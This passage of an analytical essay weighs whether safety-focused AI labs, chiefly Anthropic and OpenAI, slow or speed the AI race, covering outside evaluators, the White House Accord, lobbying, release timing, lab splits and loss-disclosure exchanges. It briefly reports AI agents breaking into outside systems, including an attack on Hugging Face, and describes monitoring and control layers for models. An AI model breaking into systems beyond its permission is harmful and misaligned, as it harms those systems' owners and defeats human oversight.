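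METR's first publications under the new arrangement partly answer these doubts. METR publicly suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted material.

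Anthropic explained that the redacted details could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about the race, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would also want the details redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to interpret it.

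### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, later in the month in which Amodei made his promise, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
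- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei later said the accord called for steps across the industry similar to his own.

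The similarity is loose. The accord requires a company to have an outside evaluator, but the evaluator need not work inside the company or have an employee's access. An auditor who reads documents the company has chosen could be enough. If OpenAI or Google gave evaluators the same access METR has at Anthropic, that would be much better evidence of imitation.

The companies also had other reasons to sign the accord, which followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In May the government had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August the government called most of the future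 signatories to a meeting about regulating frontier models. Both events came before Amodei's promise, so the government was already moving towards some kind of oversight. Anthropic's example may have made it easier to include outside evaluators, but no public evidence shows how the companies and officials settled on the text.

The accord has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives reports from the companies or can punish them. Wheeler (2026) adds in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord would not slow the race either, as Gan concluded.

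The signatories disagree about how much more is needed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Supporters of regulation can treat the accord as a first draft because it mentions possible future laws, but opponents can argue that its voluntary promises have made a law unnecessary.

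### Lobbying for law

A law can raise a rival's standards even if the rival does not care about recruits, customers or Anthropic's example. But a lab's support for regulation helps only if it makes the law stronger than it would otherwise have been, and every lab has a commercial interest in what the rules contain.

Anthropic's record in California is mixed but better than OpenAI's. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, a safety bill, to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill focused on disclosure, and the governor signed it three weeks later. Constantin reports that Amodei counts Anthropic's part in SB 53 among nine decisions that he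 says hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

Anthropic's support may have helped California's SB 53 become law, since a governor can hardly tell voters that a law is unworkable when a leading developer wants it. But SB 53 required relatively little that Anthropic was not already doing, so complying probably cost Anthropic less than it cost some competitors. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws.

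Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules that go beyond what California and New York require. Developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risk and hire independent evaluators. Federal law would override state law only on the specific safety matters it covered.

In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill in which Anthropic had tried to turn these ideas into legal text, and several advocates of AI safety were dismayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, attacked three parts of it and quoted the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government:

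| Issue | Criticism | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding state law | The federal standard is too weak to justify it | States would keep their powers over child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and Anthropic will make their role clearer |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The government must first persuade a court, when it should be able to act at once and argue later | Courts should guard against abuse of such a large power, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it |
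| Definition of catastrophic risk | The threshold is too high | It comes from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider it |

Cimino also said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He argued that people assume a company's draft bill is what the company is asking for, so a weak draft makes a weak law more likely. He also worried that the government's only source of information from inside a lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen.

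The disagreement about state law matters most for the race to the top. California's SB 53 and New York's similar law exist because states could act when Congress did not. A federal law that replaced parts of them would extend those rules to the whole country, and under Anthropic's proposal it would add outside evaluators and a way to block models. But it could also stop states from passing stricter rules later, when the danger may be better understood. If the federal standard were only slightly stronger than California's, the country could end up with weaker rules than the states would eventually have written.

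Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI wrote that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied with his list of nine costly decisions and conceded the company could have handled some of the criticism better. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, criticizes the whole industry. Atlas Daily quotes his argument that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

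In November Amodei outlined legislation that would go well beyond SB 53 and the leaked draft. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside each company, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development. Cimino had said in October that the ideas about pace were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could put them into a bill.

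## How a safety-focused lab could speed up its rivals

A lab that influences its rivals' safety practices can influence their speed too. Rivals may rush a product out because they fear the new lab will release one first. The lab may attract money and chips that would not otherwise have gone into AI, or prove that a product sells. Rivals can also learn from its research and train their own models on its outputs. The size of each effect depends on how much later the same thing would have happened without the lab.

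### OpenAI's effect on Google

Google was moving quickly on AI before OpenAI existed. It bought DeepMind in 2014, and in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player. If Altman was right about DeepMind's huge counteroffers, OpenAI made researchers more expensive from the start. But there is little public evidence that Google changed its plans because of OpenAI in those early years.

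OpenAI's influence became easier to see once it had results worth copying. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google released its own model, BERT, that October. BERT's developers made one version the same size as GPT to compare the two. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much language models could improve with size, and within two years DeepMind and Google each announced a larger one.

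Google still kept its best chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public, partly because the chatbot's mistakes could damage the company's reputation. Google became less cautious soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI labs in April.

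OpenAI eventually sped Google up, at least in releasing products. OpenAI's founders had wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first, yet in 2022 Google was more hesitant about chatbots than OpenAI was. Another company might have ended Google's hesitation a little later. But Meta's public chatbot, released in August 2022, caused far less alarm than ChatGPT did, so ending that hesitation seems to have required a product as good as ChatGPT.

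### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Time magazine reported in 2024 that Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but chose not to release it because it wanted to do more safety testing and feared starting a dangerous race.

Two accounts based on anonymous sources suggest that OpenAI hurried anyway. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, along with chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, some executives began to worry that rivals would release chatbots first. They also thought releasing an older model quickly would bring in useful feedback. Staff had ChatGPT ready about two weeks later. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders were worried about Anthropic, which they had heard was developing a chatbot.

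If The Atlantic is right, Anthropic sped up the race with a product it had deliberately held back, because OpenAI was reacting to what it expected Anthropic to do. Holding back a release can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about the decision or doesn't trust it to last. Fudenberg and Koh found the same problem with stopping a race.

The effect is probably modest. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and under the original plan the public would have had an OpenAI chatbot by about then. Fear of Anthropic therefore brought the chatbot boom forward by three or four months at most. OpenAI might have released a chatbot early even without Anthropic, because it wanted feedback and because Google and Meta also had chatbots that could worry it. But a few months matter more here than they would for most products, because Google's response and the investment that followed ChatGPT probably came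 earlier as well.

### Coding products and proof of demand

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". But if a careful company makes a great deal of money from a product, competitors learn that the product is worth building, and they may build it with less care.

Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. The timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic prompted the other releases, because OpenAI and Google were probably already working on coding agents. OpenAI had powered GitHub's coding assistant since 2021, and coding suits AI training because a computer can check whether a program works.

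There is better evidence that Anthropic's success changed OpenAI's priorities. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was cutting back side projects to concentrate on coding and business customers, and that a senior executive had called Anthropic's success a wake-up call. Even if OpenAI would have built some coding agent anyway, moving staff to that work from video apps because a competitor is winning is a change of plans.

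Anthropic seems to have kept its advantage in coding for some time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the higher overall score but put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164.

Competition over coding probably speeds up AI development more than competition over, say, image generation, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing software. A better coding agent helps its developer build the next model, and it can also help rivals who use it. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice.

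### New money and new chips

Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million. Its share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, about 650 times as much, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Not all of this is extra money for AI, since some of the buyers might have bought new OpenAI shares if Anthropic had not existed. But if an investor would otherwise have bought existing Google shares on the stock market, the money would have gone to another investor, not to Google. Buying newly issued Anthropic shares gives an AI lab cash to spend on research and chips. A new lab can therefore increase spending on AI even when its investors already owned AI stocks.

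In the short run, a new lab mostly outbids others for a limited supply of chips, which slows some of them down. Over several years, higher demand gives manufacturers a reason to make more. Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google also gave those companies a large customer for the chips they design themselves, which gave them more reason to expand an alternative to Nvidia's.

Suppose a lab buys 100,000 chips. Without the lab, prices would have been lower, rivals would have bought 60,000 of those chips, and manufacturers would not have made the other 40,000. The lab has therefore added 40,000 chips to the race and kept 60,000 from its competitors. Nobody has estimated the real proportions for Anthropic or OpenAI.

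### Shared research and copied outputs

Labs also speed each other up by sharing tools. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software and data. In March 2025 OpenAI said it would adopt the standard, and Google DeepMind did the same in April. The protocol had more to do with making AI agents useful than with making them safe. The labs could have agreed on another standard, but probably not as soon.

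A competitor can also learn from a model that its developer tries to protect. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, because the company argues for stricter limits on chip exports to China and can cite distillation as a reason why Chinese models are good despite the existing limits.

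Distillation mostly helps labs that are behind. It doesn't directly advance the frontier, but it shrinks the leader's lead, which gives the leader a reason to hurry. A company that could not copy Claude might copy a model from OpenAI or Google instead, so counting exchanges overestimates how much one more frontier lab adds to the problem. Claude adds most to the problem where it is better than the alternatives, as it has often been at coding.

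Anthropic has tried to limit this kind of copying. Constantin reports that Amodei, defending the company's record, said it had turned away companies controlled from China. Anthropic lost revenue by doing this but also protected its lead, so it is hard to tell whether it acted out of caution or commercial interest.

### What a record score measures

Some of Anthropic's founders were wary of pushing the frontier, but the company was at the frontier by late 2026. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from an earlier high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress. Lee's earlier article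 listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, so small differences between scores deserve some caution.

A record shows that a lab is ahead, but another lab would have had the best model if Anthropic didn't exist. Within about a week of Fable 5.2's record, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If OpenAI would have released the same model on the same day without Anthropic, Fable 5.2 moved the public frontier forward by only a few days.

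That "if" is the main difficulty. OpenAI's model may have been better, or come sooner, because OpenAI had spent years trying to catch up with Anthropic. But OpenAI might have moved even faster if the researchers who left to found Anthropic had stayed. The index can't show which is true. Faster progress across the whole field wouldn't settle the matter either, because every lab has also gained from more chips and from AI that helps with research.

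The index also measures something narrower than useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### An experiment with two rivals

An experiment can control what competitors know and how much they gain from hurrying. Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked them to play companies in a technology race. Their results, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cover 338 participants from 172 pairs.

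In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

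Playing unsafe put only the winner at risk, or both players if they tied. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For someone who always played unsafe, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower for those who played unsafe less often. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

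Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but 56% of choices were unsafe in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, 64% were unsafe. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how safely they played, but found no sign of this.

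In unplanned analyses, after a rival played unsafe, the odds that a player did so in the next round were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after a rival played safe. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival played safe would have a chance of about 65% to 70% after a rival played unsafe. In a different statistical model, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

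The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one more step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. But among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again.

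A two-player game can show whether people match a rival's behaviour, but not what happens when another rival joins. Every participant had exactly one opponent, so there is no comparison group with no rival or with two. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these results are associations, because each choice depends on everything that came before it. The game also leaves out harm to the public, which is the main reason to worry about an AI race.

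The results don't favour either side in the dispute over safety-focused labs. If people copy unsafe rivals, they also play more safely against safe ones, which is what Amodei hopes for. The Future of Life Institute, which has taken a side in that dispute, funded Han's work, but the paper openly reports the predictions that failed.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on the same game, including versions with three to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how company executives would behave.

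### The critics' case in November 2026

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* before Anthropic's share sale. The statement accuses the company of racing, using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and several AI researchers.

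According to the statement's website, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the statement singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. The statement is therefore mainly an accusation of hypocrisy, and it gives no estimate of how much slower the race would be without Anthropic. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, so the signatories could not easily agree on an estimate.

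Some signatories also have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023. The accusation deserves the same caution as Anthropic's praise for itself, though these ties don't make it false.

Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). His account supports the idea that each lab's existence puts pressure on the other, but it can't show how hard OpenAI would have raced if Google had been its only rival.

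Nate Soares, another signatory, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he focuses on the excuse that AI leaders give for building something they think might destroy humanity, which is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He says he isn't sure what someone in that position should do, but he argues that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

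### When "someone else would do it" is a good argument

The usual reply to critics is that rivals would have built the same things anyway. This would fully excuse a lab's effect on the race only if another company had been ready to do the same thing just as soon, with the same effect on other companies, and the lab was not the reason it was ready.

Coding agents come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because several companies were already working on them. ChatGPT is a weaker case. Google had the technology but was reluctant to release it, so it wasn't necessarily about to launch a similar product.

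The argument that someone else would have released a similar product applies only from the date they would have released it. Suppose a lab thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival would have done so three months later, and a 20% chance that nobody would have for two years. On average, the lab has brought the product forward by 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24, or 7.2 months. Two-thirds of that comes from the less likely case, so a founder who is fairly sure that someone else would release a similar product may still be speeding up development a lot.

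The argument also applies to a lab's good deeds. If rivals would soon have built Anthropic's products without it, they might also have adopted frontier safety policies without it. Anthropic's supporters can't assume that its products changed nothing while its safety policies changed a great deal, and its critics can't assume the reverse. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, avoids this mistake by crediting the company with probably having improved some competitors' safety practices beyond what they would otherwise have been.

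When every founder uses this argument, each can point to the others as proof that they were right to go ahead, but their prediction will have come true partly because they all acted on it. This could happen in the invented race described earlier, where each firm was better off racing, although all of them would have preferred that nobody built AGI.

Even then, the argument shows only that somebody would have built the technology, not that adding another builder is harmless. A new company could still change how soon AI arrives, and in most of the models of AI races described earlier, one more competitor makes the race faster or more dangerous.

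When Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he could argue that Google would build powerful AI if he did not. The founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence could point to OpenAI as well. Each new lab made it more certain that somebody would build powerful AI, which is partly why founders have a much better excuse for starting a lab in 2026 than Altman had.

Competition can also weaken safety promises. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which developers loosen their safety commitments so they don't fall behind. This speeds up AI development and gives every developer a reason to loosen them further.

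Amodei doesn't rely on the argument completely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping wouldn't change the danger if rivals would replace everything Anthropic does, so the promise makes most sense if he thinks Anthropic's choices affect what others do. He also proposes laws to control the pace of every company, which is one way to change the circumstances, as Soares demands. He and Soares still disagree about whether Anthropic should keep building at the frontier while it waits for those laws.

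## What a split does to the lab left behind and to trust between labs

The people who leave to found a splinter lab are often the ones who objected most to their employer's decisions. Their departure changes the original lab and can cause years of distrust between the two companies' leaders. The main example is the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

### What theory predicts

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Those who care most about quality complain loudest, but they are also the first to leave if they find a good alternative. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of fighting for better trains.

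Even a few departures can end internal dissent at a lab. Suppose managers will reconsider a release only if at least five people on the safety team object, and six are willing to. If two of the six leave and more compliant people replace them, the remaining four are too few to make managers reconsider, and they may stop objecting.

Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. A splinter lab could therefore help the safety staff who stay behind, because their managers know they could join it. But the threat works best when many people make it together. OpenAI's safety staff never had as much leverage as the whole staff did in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, nearly all employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days.

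*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) studied leading car, semiconductor and laser companies whose founders had left a competitor. Fairchild Semiconductor produced 24 such offshoots, including Intel and AMD. Many of the founders were senior people who left after failing to persuade their employer to back an idea. Splits were more common around a takeover or a change of chief executive. OpenAI fits this loosely, since in 2019, the year before Anthropic's founders began to leave, Altman became its chief executive and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

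In Klepper and Thompson's model, a firm tries to choose the best strategy, and its loss is the square of the distance between its choice and the best one. The firm chooses by taking a weighted average of its managers' opinions. One manager has better information than the others, who don't realise it. That manager leaves once the square of the gap between their opinion and the firm's choice exceeds the cost of starting a company.

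For example, suppose a firm's strategy is a level of caution from 0 to 10. The dissident favours 10 and has 20% of the influence, while everyone else favours 5, so the firm chooses 6. That is 4 points below what the dissident wants. The square of this gap is 16, and the dissident leaves if starting a new company costs less than that. The old firm then drops to 5, and the new one chooses 10. If 10 was the right level, the old firm's loss rises from 16 to 25. If 5 was right, its loss falls from 1 to 0.

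Klepper and Thompson's model predicts that a parent firm's performance slips before the split and that the offshoot does better than its parent. They acknowledge that they virtually built the second result into the model by giving the dissident better information. They also measure success commercially and leave out competition between the two firms, which is the main worry with AI labs.

*Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) presents a related model in which founders leave to continue something their employer is abandoning. This situation is closer to how Anthropic's founders saw OpenAI's attitude to safety.

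The lab left behind may recover. McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee (2009), in *A Good Riddance?*, found that hard disk drive makers fell behind technologically at first when former employees founded a successful competitor, but later overtook firms that had no such split. They suggest that losing people can push a firm to adapt. OpenAI remained technically strong after Anthropic's founders left, but a lab can recover technically and still be less cautious than it was before the split.

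### OpenAI's safety staff after 2020

OpenAI lost some very senior people in the split. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research site, Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy. Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment work, left in January 2021 to start a nonprofit that METR later grew out of.

OpenAI rebuilt its alignment team under Jan Leike, who arrived from DeepMind the same month. The team helped develop InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The split probably did not simply end concern about safety at OpenAI, since the company made this promise two and a half years later.

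Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power it had been promised. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. In October, Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left, and OpenAI broke up his team.

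Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to disparage the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the condition. Such a rule discourages employees from leaving and from speaking out, and the departure of Anthropic's founders did not cause it.

Growth would have caused much of this trouble anyway. After ChatGPT, OpenAI hired quickly and had products to sell. Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 staff, has not had a comparable split, but former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that growth has at times made it hard to keep its safety-conscious culture. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a run of public resignations from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, was among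 those who resigned. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

The split probably mattered because it removed people senior enough to argue with Altman about how to release ChatGPT, and because it gave unhappy staff an attractive place to go. Nobody knows whether the people who left would have won that argument. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024. Some people have moved the other way. VKTR, a technology news site, reports that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI.

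### The firings of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

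The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI needs rules about confidential information, and the researchers may have broken them. But if the rules are unclear about what staff can tell an evaluator, firing people for breaking them will make others say less. To judge the firings, outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared, what permission they had and whether OpenAI punished similar breaches that did not involve safety. The firings came almost six years after Anthropic's founders left, so the split can explain very little about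 them.

### Whether to leave or stay

The day before OpenAI announced the firings, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does safety research outside those companies, so he has an alternative to promote.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have begun to vest, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that pressure to race would force it to cut corners. His announcement had more than 115 million views within days. A public resignation lets someone leave and protest at the same time, but each person can do it only once. Anthropic's founders, in contrast, said nothing about OpenAI in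 their first public announcement.

The main argument for staying is that many safety measures need someone inside the company to carry them out. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even at a reckless company, about ten people who took the danger seriously could do useful work, as long as their measures were undemanding enough for managers to accept. If they all resigned, their replacements might not attempt this work.

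Staff can also put pressure on companies other than their own. In February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressing Anthropic to relax its limits on military use, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter supporting Anthropic. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in a blog post, Reece 2026). The letter would have meant much less from people who had already resigned, as would *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement in which employees warned about the pressure not to slow down alone.

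But someone who stays to prevent the worst can find a reason to stay no matter how bad things become. Hirschman noticed this problem in organisations that harm the public. A railway passenger who switches to a lorry escapes the bad trains, but a researcher who leaves OpenAI still lives in a world with OpenAI's models, so staying seems more important as the company becomes more dangerous. Researchers can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make staying pointless, such as managers overruling the safety team on a serious danger.

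The effect of leaving also depends on where people go. A researcher who joins an independent evaluator takes skills away from the race, while one who founds another frontier lab may add to it. An April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, satirizes the second choice by proposing a new, safer lab as if the idea were untried.

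### A reason to distrust rivals

Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors, because it justifies working at the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. If its staff came to trust OpenAI more, they would find it harder to defend their own speed.

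Zarkesh believes that Anthropic attracts altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he does not accuse them of lying. But people who have built their lives around doing good find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may have done harm, and a low opinion of OpenAI protects them from that thought. Zarkesh says he did not see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

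The argument identifies a motive for distrust, but a convenient belief can still be true. Someone who has resigned also has a motive to believe that resigning was right. Anthropic shares this problem with OpenAI, whose founders justified their own company by their fear of Google.

### What happened when OpenAI shared its data

A recent exchange between the two companies gives a limited test. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

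OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published perplexity measurements for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.16 a year after that.

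Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each lab promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Zarkesh called the disclosure an "olive branch", because labs guard this information closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also recognised that OpenAI might favour a loss-based limit out of self-interest.

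Amodei mentioned the disclosure in one sentence of his long essay of 30 November. As 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) translates it, he praised the measure as a step towards a yardstick for capabilities. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), saying he was "responding in kind" and was eager to collaborate.

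So Anthropic reciprocated within 12 days, which counts against the idea that it was unwilling to cooperate with OpenAI. It may have acted partly under public pressure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" If such comparisons influenced Anthropic, this was a small race to the top in which OpenAI set the example.

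Zarkesh had also predicted that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any way of slowing down, and Kaplan did list three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much stronger model.

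This objection is weak evidence of bias, because Zarkesh made much the same point. Kaplan also presented the drawbacks as problems that a full system of limits would have to solve, not as reasons to give up.

The companies' leaders agree about more than this history suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules even before Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Altman and Musk then backed Amodei's call, though Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. But each company tends to propose the measures that would require it to change least. Amodei, for example, wants the law to require outside evaluators inside every lab, and Anthropic already has them.

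### When distrust is reasonable

Anthropic's staff have real reasons to distrust OpenAI, including the computing power it reportedly never gave its safety team and its pressure on departing employees. OpenAI's staff could distrust Anthropic too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum summary of one critic's case, includes the claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that the company would not push the frontier, which it later did. A lab that trusts a rival too easily may slow down alone, while one that trusts too little may miss an agreement that both would have kept, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

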